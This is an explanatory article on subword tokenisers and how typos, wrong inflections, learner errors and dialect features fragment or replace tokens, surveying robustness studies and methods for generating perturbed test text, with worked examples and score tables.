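# Subword tokenisation and robustness to misspelling, non-standard inflection and second-language errors

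## Subword tokenisers and the kinds of non-standard text

A subword tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often whole common words and fragments of rare ones. Most language models and machine-translation systems receive text as a sequence of these pieces. This works well on edited prose and less well on unedited text. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, gave a translation system the Finnish sentence *Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta*, which it correctly translated as "It certainly seems very likely". When they changed one letter, turning *tuntuu* ("seems") into *tumtuu*, the system produced "It will probably darken quite probably".

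A Finnish reader would spot the typo and read on. The misspelled word is ambiguous on its own, because *tumtuu* is also one letter away from *tummuu* ("darkens"). The rest of the sentence leaves little doubt about the meaning, but the system still got it wrong. Unexpected word endings and learners' mistakes cause the same problem, because they change which pieces the model receives, and quality drops on text that a person would understand. Researchers have tried remedies at every stage, from correcting the input to abandoning subwords, and several of these reduce quality somewhat on clean text.

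### Why pieces and not words

Early neural translation systems kept one vocabulary entry per word, typically 30,000 to 50,000 in total, and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" symbol. This lost a lot of information, because languages keep producing new words. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) examined 100 rare words from their German training data, all outside the 50,000 most frequent, and found 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent affix. A translator who has never seen *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* can still work out "sewage treatment plant" from its parts, and researchers hoped that a network given the parts could do the same.

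Splitting text into single characters also removes the unknown-word problem, but it makes sequences much longer, so the network needs more computation and must carry information over greater distances. Subword tokenisers compromise by keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces that also occur in other words.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994 that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to words. It starts with every word spelled out in characters, plus a mark for the end of the word (here "·"). It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols within words, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges.

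The sample code that Sennrich and colleagues printed uses a corpus of four words: *low* (5 occurrences), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). On the first count, *e* followed by *s* occurs 9 times, 6 in *newest* and 3 in *widest*. The pairs *s t* and *t ·* also reach 9, and the code breaks the tie by taking whichever pair it met first. Ten merges give this:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece | Words affected |
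|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | newest, widest |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | newest, widest |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | newest, widest |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | low, lower |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | low, lower |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | newest |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | newest |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | newest |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· | low |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | widest |

The vocabulary has grown from 11 symbols to 21. *Newest* and *low* have become single pieces, while *lower*, the rarest word, is still split into *low*, *e*, *r* and *·*.

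To split a word that was not in the corpus, the tokeniser breaks it into single symbols and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Lowest* starts as seven symbols. Merges 1 to 3 produce *est·*, and merges 4 and 5 produce *low*. No other merge applies, so the result is *low* + *est·*, which happens to be how a linguist would divide the word. However, if two letters of *newest* are swapped to give *newset*, the single piece becomes the five pieces *new*, *s*, *e*, *t* and *·*. Fragmentation is this splitting of a word into more, and less familiar, pieces after a small change in spelling.

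BPE builds its vocabulary from frequency alone, with no information about grammar or correct spelling. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser trained on web text may well have the typo *teh* as a single token, whereas one trained on carefully edited text would split it. The 14 tokenisers they compare have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries, for a model that works on raw bytes, to more than 256,000. Many current tokenisers run BPE over bytes instead of characters, so no input can fall outside the vocabulary.

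### WordPiece and the unigram model

WordPiece, the tokenisation method used in Google's BERT language model, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs. At each step it chooses the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text, whereas BPE chooses the most frequent pair.

The unigram language model works in the opposite direction, from a vocabulary that is much too big. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gives every piece a probability and assumes that pieces occur independently, so that a segmentation of a text into pieces $x_1, \dots, x_M$ has probability

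$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i).$$

The training loop estimates the probabilities of the pieces and computes how much the likelihood of the corpus would fall without each one. It then discards the pieces whose removal lowers the likelihood least, keeping for instance the best 80%, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Single characters always stay. To split new text, the tokeniser picks the segmentation with the highest probability. This tends to consist of few, frequent pieces, because the probabilities of the pieces are multiplied together and each additional one shrinks the product.

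Any subword vocabulary allows many splits of the same text, and the unigram model adds a ranking of them. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", among them *Hell/o/world* and *H/ello/world* (leaving out the marks for spaces). A network receives these two splits as the numbers 13586, 137, 255 and 320, 7363, 255. Only the last number matches, though a reader would see the same two words. The split that a tokeniser normally produces is called its canonical segmentation, and ordinary training uses almost no others.

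BPE remains the standard for large language models. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes this to fast implementations, which made BPE the default in popular training frameworks, and to the influence of open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. The unigram model needs more computation and is harder to implement, but its pieces match the meaningful parts of words more closely.

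### Inflection and base form

Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar, such as tense or number. *Took*, *taken* and *taking* are inflected forms of *take*, which is their base form, or lemma, the form listed in a dictionary. English has relatively little inflection, but Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) found in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* that about 18% of the words in their English text were inflected.

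Subword vocabularies treat inflection unevenly. A tokeniser may keep *dogs* as one piece or split it into *dog* and *s*, depending on how often the word occurred. Irregular forms usually can't be split this way. *Went* and *go* have no letters in common, so the model has to learn from context alone that they are the same verb, and learn separately that *went*, *took* and *kept* share a tense. A speaker who says *I have went* has picked the wrong form from a small set that every English speaker knows, but for the model *went* is a separate token that rarely follows *have*.

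### Four kinds of non-standard text

Papers on robustness often call all departures from standard spelling and grammar "noise". The term covers at least four kinds of departure with different causes, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another, or may make it worse.

In a typing slip, the writer knows how to spell the word but hits a neighbouring key, drops a letter or reverses two. Slips can occur almost anywhere in a word, so most of the resulting strings are rare, though some, such as *teh*, are common.

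Spelling errors such as *definately* and *seperate* come from not knowing the standard form or from writing what one hears. Many people make the same errors, so a model's web training text will contain the most common ones thousands of times. It is much less likely to contain a word with a letter deleted at random, so random corruption is a poor substitute for real misspellings.

A grammatical error by a second-language (L2) writer can leave every word correctly spelled. Typical cases are a missing article, the wrong preposition or tense, or a verb that does not agree with its subject. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared English essays by learners with ten different first languages and found about ten characteristic features per language at each level of proficiency. One of its altered test questions begins "Joe has twice as many car as Robert". *Car* is as ordinary a piece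 as *cars*, so the tokeniser splits the text normally, and the difficulty comes from an unusual sequence of familiar pieces.

Dialects such as African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Colloquial Singapore English (CSE, or Singlish) have their own grammatical rules, so their forms are not errors. Tan and colleagues quote an AAVE speaker from a corpus of recorded interviews: "I be over with my friends." The uninflected *be* marks a habit, so changing it to *am* would make the sentence about where the speaker is now. CSE grammar shows the influence of Chinese and Malay, and its speakers use particles such as *lah*, *lor* and *hor* that Standard English lacks. The electronic atlas eWAVE, compiled by 84 linguists, records 235 such grammatical features across 77 varieties of English.

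Readers cannot always tell from the text alone which kind it belongs to. "I have try it already", from a Singaporean computer forum, could come from a fluent CSE speaker or from a learner in Madrid. The difference hardly matters when testing whether a model can handle the sentence, but it matters a good deal for a program that corrects the sentence before the model processes it.

The kind of non-standard text also seems to affect how much accuracy falls. Lee and colleagues rewrote six standard question sets into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English and tested seven language models on them. The largest fall in accuracy was 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for a learner variety. Part of that gap arises because they changed the learner English questions more. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they applied an average of 2.48 features per question for learner English and 1.67 for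 dialects, and the learner versions also had simpler vocabulary.

Second-language speakers alone make up the majority of English speakers. Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, put the number of English speakers in 2026 at 1,493 million, of whom 372 million speak it as a first language and 1,121 million as a second. Looser criteria for who counts as a speaker bring the total to around two billion. Dialect speakers are harder to count because Ethnologue lists languages and gives no separate figure for AAVE or CSE. The count also depends on which varieties are classed as dialects. Ethnologue treats Nigerian Pidgin, with 121 million speakers, as a separate language, and Lee and colleagues likewise left English-based pidgins and creoles out of their dialects.

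### The scores

Experiments on subword tokenisers and non-standard text use a handful of scores. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, suits tasks with a fixed set of answers.

F1 scores answers that can be partly right. It is the harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, of precision $P$, the share of the output that is correct, and recall $R$, the share of the correct answer that the output contains. If the right answer is "Paris" and the model gives "Paris, France", precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. Sennrich and colleagues used a version of F1 to test whether subwords helped with rare words in English–German translation. On words outside the 50,000 most frequent, F1 was 36.8% with a back-up dictionary and 41.8% with BPE. On words that never occurred in training, the dictionary system scored higher, 36.8% to 33.6%, perhaps because copying an unknown name unchanged is often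 correct.

BLEU, the traditional score for translation, measures how many of the output's words and sequences of two, three and four words also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100. The reference for the Finnish sentence is "It certainly seems probable." The good translation shares its first three words with the reference, and the bad one shares only "It". But BLEU gives no credit for "very likely" in place of "probable", because it compares strings, not meanings. COMET addresses this weakness with a neural network trained on human quality ratings. The network takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference, and predicts how a person would rate the translation.

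Switching to subwords raised Sennrich and colleagues' BLEU scores by up to 1.1 points on English–German and 1.3 on English–Russian. Niu and colleagues misspelled each word of their test sets with a probability of one in ten, and the BLEU scores of their BPE systems fell from 24.3 to 21.3 for Finnish to English and from 39.7 to 29.4 for English to German. The systems and test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a modest rate of typos lowered BLEU by several times as much as subwords had raised it.

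## How a changed letter or ending alters the token sequence

An error in the text affects a model only by changing the tokens it receives. A misspelling usually splits a familiar word into smaller pieces, because the vocabulary lacks the new string. A wrong inflection usually produces another correctly spelled word, so the tokeniser replaces one familiar token with another without splitting the word. The new token is difficult for the model because it rarely appeared next to the surrounding tokens in the training text.

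### Misspellings and fragmentation

*Young* is a common English word and typically a single token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of a stray letter that turns it into *youneg*, which the tokeniser splits into *you* and *neg*. Neither piece relates to age, and *you* is a very frequent word with its own meaning.

Different tokenisers split the same typo differently. When Altıntaş and colleagues typed *doctor* as *doctro*, OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser split it into *doct* + *ro*, Meta's Llama 3.2 tokeniser into *do* + *ct* + *ro*, and the multilingual BERT (mBERT) tokeniser into *doc* + *tro*. All three store *doctor* as one token, which appears in none of these sequences.

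A misplaced space damages two words at once. The Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* means "number of days", from *gün* ("day") and *sayı* ("number"). If the typist presses the space bar one letter late, it becomes *güns ayısı*, and three of the tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared split the two versions as follows:

| Tokeniser | *gün sayısı* | *güns ayısı* | Pieces that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
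| Llama 3.2 | gün + sayısı | gü + ns + ay + ısı | none |
| mBERT | gün + sayısı | gün + s + ay + ısı | gün |
| GPT-4o | g + ün + say + ısı | gün + s + ay + ısı | ısı |

The altered text keeps every letter in the right order, and a Turkish reader would hardly pause, but Llama 3.2's tokeniser replaces two of the original tokens with four new ones. One of them, *ay*, is the Turkish word for "moon" or "month", although the question is about the number of days in a week.

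In the GPT-4o row, the phrase has four pieces both before and after the error, but only one of them is the same, so counting pieces is not enough to measure the change. The sequence changes less with GPT-2's tokeniser, whose vocabulary comes from English text, than with these three. Five of its seven pieces stay the same, all of them single letters, because it had already split the Turkish almost letter by letter.

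### Wrong inflections and replaced tokens

*She has took the bus* and *I have went* contain only correctly spelled words. *Took* and the correct form, *taken*, are both common enough to be single tokens, so the error changes one token without changing the length of the sequence.

A misspelling that happens to produce a real word can replace one token with another and leave the rest of the sequence unchanged. Altıntaş and colleagues changed *week* to *weak* in the prompt "The number of days in a week is". Both words are single tokens and the other seven words stayed the same, but 6 of their 14 models, which differ only in their tokenisers, no longer chose the right answer.

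The two routes are fairly separate in English because its endings are few and short. In Turkish, where one word can carry a string of endings, a grammatical error often moves the token boundaries as well. *Saatteki* means roughly "that is in the hour", from *saat* ("hour"), an ending for "in" and the linking ending *ki*. The ending for "in" is *de* after some sounds and *te* after others, and a learner who picks the wrong one writes *saatdeki*. The tokenisers of Google's Gemma 2 and the multilingual model BLOOM split the correct form into *sa* + *atte* + *ki*, which breaks up the word for "hour", but they split the incorrect form into its grammatical parts, *saat* + *de* + *ki*.

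The word *ineğin* ("cow's") gives an even odder result. It comes from *inek* ("cow"), whose final *k* softens to *ğ* before the ending. A learner who misses this rule writes *inekin*. mBERT's tokeniser cannot represent the correct form and replaces the whole word with the "unknown" symbol, but it splits the error into *in* + *ekin*. The misspelling therefore gives the model more information than the correct spelling. These examples are individual words, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that an error can improve a split if the original split was bad.

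### Why related forms share so few pieces

Replacing a token does more harm because the new token has no visible resemblance to the old one. Each token is an entry in a list, and the numbers for *take* and *took* are no more related than those for any other two entries.

Splitting the words further would not help with irregular verbs. A tokeniser only cuts words, so each piece is a run of letters from the original word, and no way of cutting *took* yields *take*. If the tokeniser split words into single letters, the two would share *t* and *k*, but so would unrelated words such as *tank* and *kite*.

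Regular inflected verbs contain all or most of their base form, so a tokeniser could in principle expose the relation between the two. Tan and colleagues use an invented example to show why it may not. If a tokeniser splits *danced* into *dance* + *d* and *dancing* into *danc* + *ing*, the model has to learn two stems for one verb. If it also splits *entered* into *enter* + *ed*, the model has to learn two markers, *d* and *ed*, for one tense. When they ran real tokenisers with vocabularies of about 30,000 symbols on these words, each word stayed a single token, which removes the inconsistency but also hides the relation between the forms.

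With 20,000 symbols, their tokenisers did split some inflected forms, and the three methods disagreed:

| Word | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *climbs* | clim + bs | climb + s | splits before the ending |
| *dreaming* | dre + aming | dreaming (whole) | splits before the ending |
| *tumbled* | t + umbled | tum + bled | splits before the ending |

BPE splits *tumbled* in a strange place, probably because it merges symbols that often occur together and the letters *umbled* also occur in *stumbled*, *crumbled* and *mumbled*. The unigram model, which compares whole segmentations, split all three words at the grammatical boundary.

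When a learner writes *he climb the wall*, the effect on the token sequence depends on how the tokeniser splits *climbs*. If it splits the word into *climb* + *s*, dropping the ending removes one token and leaves the verb in place. If it splits the word into *clim* + *bs*, and *climb* has its own entry, the correct and incorrect forms share no tokens.

### Larger vocabularies hide more

As the vocabulary grows, the tokeniser has room for more whole words, and inflected forms are among the first to fill it. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, trained WordPiece tokenisers of several sizes on Turkish text and followed what happened to individual words. *Okudum* ("I read", in the past tense) consists of the stem *oku*, the past ending *du* and *m* for "I". On the largest training corpus, about 80 GB, the results were these:

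| Vocabulary size | Pieces per word | Typical treatment of *okudum* |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.6 | single letters |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | single letters |
| 20,000 | 2.3 | stem and ending, or whole |
| 32,000 | 1.7 | stem and ending, or whole |
| 52,000 | 1.4 | one token |
| 128,000 | 1.18 | one token |

With the largest vocabularies, *okudum* and *okudular* ("they read") are each a single token, so the stem and past ending they share no longer appear as tokens in the input. Some rarer forms are still split, but in odd places. *Evleriniz* ("your houses") becomes *evlerini* + *z*, which splits the ending that means "your".

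Very small vocabularies are no better, since splitting words into single letters takes more computation and leaves neither stems nor endings as units. Altinok recommends a middle range of 1.4 to 1.7 pieces per word for Turkish, which on the largest corpus means a vocabulary of 32,000 to 52,000 entries. Tasks that depend on grammar, such as labelling parts of speech, benefit most when endings are separate tokens, while tasks that depend on overall meaning tolerate whole-word tokens better. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026) reports the same tendency for Irish, where tokenisers stored more whole words and split less as their vocabularies grew from 8,000 to 64,000 entries.

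Tan and colleagues paired English sentences with copies containing wrong inflections, tokenised both and compared the two sequences. The larger the vocabulary, the less similar the sequences were. They attribute this to sequence length. A larger vocabulary splits a sentence into fewer tokens, so each changed token is a larger share of the sequence. For example, two changed tokens make up 5% of a 40-token sequence but 8% of a 25-token one. The drop in similarity is therefore partly an effect of sequence length, and on its own it doesn't prove that a larger vocabulary makes a model less robust.

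### Counting pieces in noisy text

The simplest measure of how misspellings change the token sequence is fertility, the average number of pieces per word. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) measured it on a standard set of translation test sentences, before and after replacing letters with their neighbours on each language's keyboard. Korean script groups letters into syllable blocks, so they first split the blocks into single keystrokes.

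The comparison covers the tokenisers of four systems. OPUS is a family of small translation models, each trained for a single language pair. NLLB is Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model built on Llama 2 and adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Pieces per word, clean → noised | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
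|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 → 2.71 | 1.40 → 2.20 | 1.42 → 2.47 | 1.24 → 2.23 |
| Portuguese | 1.29 → 2.62 | 1.53 → 2.21 | 1.88 → 2.55 | 1.71 → 2.34 |
| Korean | 1.75 → 2.93 | 2.03 → 3.02 | 6.37 → 7.44 | 4.17 → 5.12 |

When English text is altered, the OPUS tokeniser's output more than doubles, from 1.25 pieces per word to 2.71. NLLB's starts slightly higher but increases by 57%, ending lower. GPT-3.5's produces as few pieces per word as OPUS's on clean English but increases by 80%, so a low count on clean text does not by itself determine how badly a tokeniser fragments altered text.

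Longer sequences also take more time to process, so typos make translation slower as well as worse. This is true even of a missing letter, which shortens the text but lengthens the token sequence.

Fertility doesn't measure whether the pieces stay the same, as the GPT-4o row for *güns ayısı* showed. Peters and Martins therefore also computed the F1 score between the clean and noised token sequences for Korean, with an error in every word. Precision is the share of noised pieces that also occur in the clean sequence, and recall is the share of clean pieces that also occur in the noised sequence. A score of 100 would mean that the errors had not changed the pieces.

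| Error in every Korean word | OPUS | NLLB | GPT-3.5 | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | 21.6 | 27.6 | 39.5 | 50.0 |
| Letter dropped | 27.3 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 62.4 |
| Neighbouring key | 33.8 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| Letter doubled | 36.9 | 45.7 | 65.5 | 74.8 |

The tokenisers rank in the same order for every type of error, and this order matches their counts on clean Korean in the previous table. Tower's tokeniser cuts Korean most finely and keeps the most pieces, while OPUS's cuts it least and keeps the fewest.

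### Why fine splitting limits the change

The Korean fertility figures suggest the reason. Keyboard errors add about one piece per word in all four systems (1.18 for OPUS, 0.99 for NLLB, 1.07 for Tower and 0.95 for GPT-3.5), but one extra piece changes a word of fewer than two pieces much more than a word of six. A typo spoils the piece it falls in and perhaps the one next to it, so a one-piece word is lost entirely, while a six-piece word keeps four or five of its pieces.

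A byte-level tokeniser represents *doctor* as six tokens and *doctro* as the same six with the last two swapped, whereas GPT-4o's tokeniser gives the two spellings no tokens in common. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be affected more by noise than those that use smaller units.

Peters and Martins caution that the pattern in the Korean scores doesn't hold for their other languages. None of the four tokenisers splits English or Portuguese finely, with clean counts between 1.24 and 1.88, so there is much less variation in fineness for the overlap to correlate with.

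Tower's tokeniser splits Korean finely because its vocabulary holds few Korean words, not because it was designed to protect against typos. This lengthens the token sequence of every Korean sentence, with or without errors. A clean Korean word averages 6.37 tokens in Tower and 1.75 in OPUS, so the same text takes more than three times as many tokens in Tower.

### Typos compared with missing words

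A misspelled word disturbs the token sequence more than a missing one. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, replaced one character in ten at random in one copy of their test sentences and deleted one word in ten from another. They then counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to recover the clean sequence, as a share of its length. Across five tokenisers, this share was 0.09 to 0.11 for deleted words and 0.66 to 0.86 for altered characters.

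Part of this gap arises because a one-in-ten chance of changing each character leaves at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words, whereas the other copy loses only 10% of its words. The difference per edit is smaller but still clear. One changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

The same number of typos changes more tokens when they are scattered over many words than when they are clustered. Tao and colleagues kept the share of corrupted characters constant and grouped them into longer and longer runs. The number of changed tokens per clean token fell from 0.73 with isolated characters to 0.36 with runs of twelve. Once a word has broken up into smaller tokens, further errors in it change little.

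Different tokenisers split a misspelled word differently, and this shows up in the scores of the models that use them. Tao and colleagues tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors. They measured the share of its score on clean text that each model kept when the text contained character errors. Across all nine models, the standard deviation of this share was 14.2% of the mean. Within two groups of models that shared a tokeniser, it was only 5.6% and 8.6%. The groups are small, but this is what we would expect if much of the difference between models came from their tokenisers.

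### What token overlap leaves out

Overlap scores and token counts treat every changed token alike, although some changes matter much more than others. Writing *weak* for *week* changes only one token, yet it defeated 6 of 14 models. Tao and colleagues found that when a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the model's internal representation of the sentence about three times as far. A misspelling leaves most of a word's information in place, though in an unfamiliar form, whereas deleting the word removes it.

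Peters and Martins's results also show that a large difference in overlap need not produce a large difference in translation quality. With keyboard errors in Korean, Tower's tokeniser scored 71.9 for overlap and NLLB's only 42.3, yet the systems would lose about 24 and 26 COMET points respectively if every word contained an error. The systems also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect.

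One explanation is that the network's early layers may combine *you* and *neg* into something close to *young*, in which case a complete change of tokens would do little lasting harm. A typo normally introduces both wrong letters and an unusual split. To separate these effects, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* tests misspelled words alongside correctly spelled words split into as many tokens as the typo would have produced.

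## Building test text with misspellings and learner errors

To measure how an error affects a model, researchers need the same sentence with and without the error. People rarely write both versions, so most test sets start with clean text, and a program adds the errors. A deliberate change like this, which should preserve the meaning, is called a perturbation. Errors added by a program are called synthetic noise, to distinguish them from natural noise, the errors people actually make.

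The methods range from shuffling letters at random to collecting sentences that learners wrote. Most of them can be applied to "Its ratification would require 226 votes", a sentence from a news test set for translation systems.

### Typing slips

Five operations on single characters account for most synthetic misspellings:

| Operation | Slip it imitates | *require* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two keys struck in the wrong order | *requrie* |
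| Deletion | A key missed | *requre* |
| Insertion | A second key struck along with the right one | *requiore* |
| Duplication | A key struck twice | *requuire* |
| Neighbouring key | A finger landing one key away | *reqyire* |

The experimenter also chooses what share of the words to alter. Peters and Martins altered between 10% and 100% of them and used one operation at a time, which let them compare the damage from swaps and dropped letters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, mixed the operations and used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. In the six-word sentence above, these rates produce one, two and four typos.

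If the program picks words and letters purely at random, many of the results look unlike anything a typist would produce. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote a program, MulTypo, that follows what earlier research had found about typing. Long words attract more typos, so the chance of picking a word $w$ grows with the square root of its length $|w|$:

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}}$$

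MulTypo is twice as likely to put a typo in *Ratification*, which has twelve letters, as in *Its*, which has three. Within a word, it favours the later letters. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, so it can turn *require* into *requrie* but never into *reqiure*, because the right hand types both *u* and *i*. It does not change *226*, because a different digit would change the correct answer.

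Zhao and colleagues then asked at least 15 people per language which sentences contained natural-looking typos. On average, raters accepted 10.0 of 15 English sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 of 15 from a program that used the same four operations without the keyboard rules. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of 12 languages, with Arabic the exception. Raters still rejected a third of its English sentences, perhaps because some had typos in 70% of their words.

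These details greatly affect the scores. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, school mathematics problems in which 70% of the words contained a typo. It scored 12.0 with random typos and 38.8 with MulTypo's. They suggest that the model's training data contained similar typos. But it scored only 16.4 with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The Wikipedia errors also include some words that an editor replaced with a word of a different meaning, which can change a problem so that no reader could recover the original.

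### Lists of real misspellings

A program can also insert real errors that people have made. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) collected lists of words with the wrong forms people had written for them. They then replaced every word in their test text that had an entry, choosing at random if it had several wrong forms. With an English list, the example might become "It's ratifacation would require 226 votes", which looks much more like something a person would write than *reqyire* does.

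The French list covered 65,156 words and came from Wikipedia edits. The German list covered 1,344 words and combined Wikipedia revisions with learners' texts. The Czech list covered 6,036 words and came from essays by non-native speakers. The study's "natural noise" is therefore a mixture of slips, spelling errors and learners' wrong endings.

Even the short German list altered 40% of the words in the test text, because it contained many common words. It altered only 25% of words longer than four letters, so the long words that a tokeniser is most likely to split were left unaltered more often, which is a general limitation of the method. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) made the rate adjustable by giving each word a set probability of receiving a real misspelling, but fewer words changed than the probability implied, because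 many had no listed misspelling.

Belinkov and Bisk compared their lists with four kinds of synthetic noise. The first swapped two neighbouring letters in each word, leaving the first and last letters in place, and the second replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key. The third shuffled all the letters between the first and the last, which could turn *require* into *rieruqe*. The fourth shuffled every letter, as in *uqrieer*. They applied each kind to every word that was long enough.

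They tested three translation systems of the time. Nematus used BPE subwords, char2char read and wrote single characters, and charCNN built a representation of each word from its characters. The BLEU scores for German to English were:

| System | Clean | Real errors | One swap per word | One wrong key per word | All letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
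| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This paper did much to establish that neural translation is fragile, but its scores come from 2017 systems under a very severe test. A wrong key in every word is far from ordinary typing. The real errors did less damage than the swaps, but they affected only 40% of the words, so we can't tell from the table whether a real misspelling is easier to translate than a synthetic one.

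Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors by hand. About 34% were phonetic spellings, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* ("nevertheless"), and 32% left out a letter, such as *erfaren* for *erfahren* ("experience"). The rest included wrong verb endings, added letters and swaps. None of their four kinds of synthetic noise directly imitated either of the two most common types.

### Inserted grammatical errors

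Inserting a grammatical error takes more preparation than inserting a typo, because the program has to find a place in the sentence where a learner could make one. Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, used a collection of student essays from the National University of Singapore in which annotators had marked each error with one of 27 codes. They counted how often students confused particular articles and prepositions so that they could insert errors at similar rates.

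A parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) marks the places in each clean sentence where an error could go, such as the start of a noun phrase. The error-generating program samples one of these places, then samples an error from the alternatives for that place. For articles, the alternatives are *a*, *an*, *the* and no article. Each sentence gets exactly one error, or none if it has no suitable place.

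The authors created one such test set for each of four grammatical errors, and a fifth with one deleted letter per sentence. They then translated all of them from English to Spanish with a system that had seen only clean text in training:

| Inserted error | Example sentence | BLEU on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its ratification would require 226 votes | 33.0 |
| Subject–verb agreement | (unchanged) | 32.1 |
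| Preposition | … would require *for* 226 votes | 32.0 |
| Article | … would require *the* 226 votes | 31.3 |
| One deleted letter | … would *requre* 226 votes | 29.6 |
| Noun number | … would require 226 *vote* | 29.3 |

The example has no agreement error because *require* keeps the same form after *would* whatever the subject. Only 82% of the test sentences had a place for an agreement error, compared with more than 98% for the other types, so the drop in that row is small partly because more sentences were left unchanged.

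Wrong noun number did slightly more damage than a typo, although it leaves every word correctly spelled. Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out that nouns carry much of the content and that in Spanish a noun's number also affects other words, such as the verb. Sometimes the context shows that the writer meant the plural, as in "226 vote". But if a program changes *the appeals* to *the appeal* and nothing else in the sentence shows the number, a singular translation is faithful to the altered text and still lowers the BLEU score.

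Errors averaged together as one type also differed widely in their effect. Confusing *a* with *an* made no difference to the translations, while replacing *the* with *a* lowered BLEU by 4.1 points on the sentences concerned. Writing *with* instead of *in* lowered it by 6.7 points, but leaving *in* out lowered it by only 1.8, presumably because guessing a missing preposition is easier than ignoring a wrong one.

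### Dialects by rule

Dialect features follow grammatical rules, so a program can use those rules to add the features to Standard English text. In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 189 of the 235 features in the eWAVE atlas, covering at least 80% of the recorded features of each of 50 dialects. Their program labels the parts of speech and grammatical relations in a sentence, then applies the chosen dialect's rules one after another. It always applies features that eWAVE marks as obligatory, and applies those of middling frequency with 60% probability and rare ones with 30%.

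Some of the rules restructure the whole sentence. For Colloquial Singapore English, "John was scolded by his boss" can become "John give his boss scold". Others change a single ending. One rule, for dialects that include Indian English, removes the plural ending after a number and turns the example into "Its ratification would require 226 vote", the same sentence that the learner-error program produced. Other rules give "He speak English" and "He catched the ball", which a learner could equally have written.

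Ziems and colleagues had 72 native speakers of ten dialects check the output. Only 92 of the 189 rules received enough ratings. For each of these, at least 81% of the examples passed, and 55 rules made no mistakes. Small error rates add up when several rules apply to one sentence. For conversational questions, the speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered sentences in Chicano English, which differs little from Standard American English, but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program made more changes.

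The stress tests covered three tasks: answering questions about a passage, turning a question into a database query, and translation. In the first two, the program altered only the user's question and left the passage or database as it was. These are the scores of models that had received no dialect training:

| English variety | Question answering (F1, RoBERTa) | Database queries (exact match, T5-3B) | Translation into German (BLEU, NLLB 1.3B) |
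|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | 71.7 | 42.6 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 69.7 | 40.6 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 65.3 | 37.5 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 68.5 | 34.2 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 60.7 | 25.3 |

Colloquial Singapore English has many obligatory features, and scores fell most on it in every comparison, with a loss of about 41% of the BLEU score in translation. Ziems and colleagues examined wrong answers and suspected that two features in particular caused errors, dropped prepositions and the use of *one* to introduce a relative clause.

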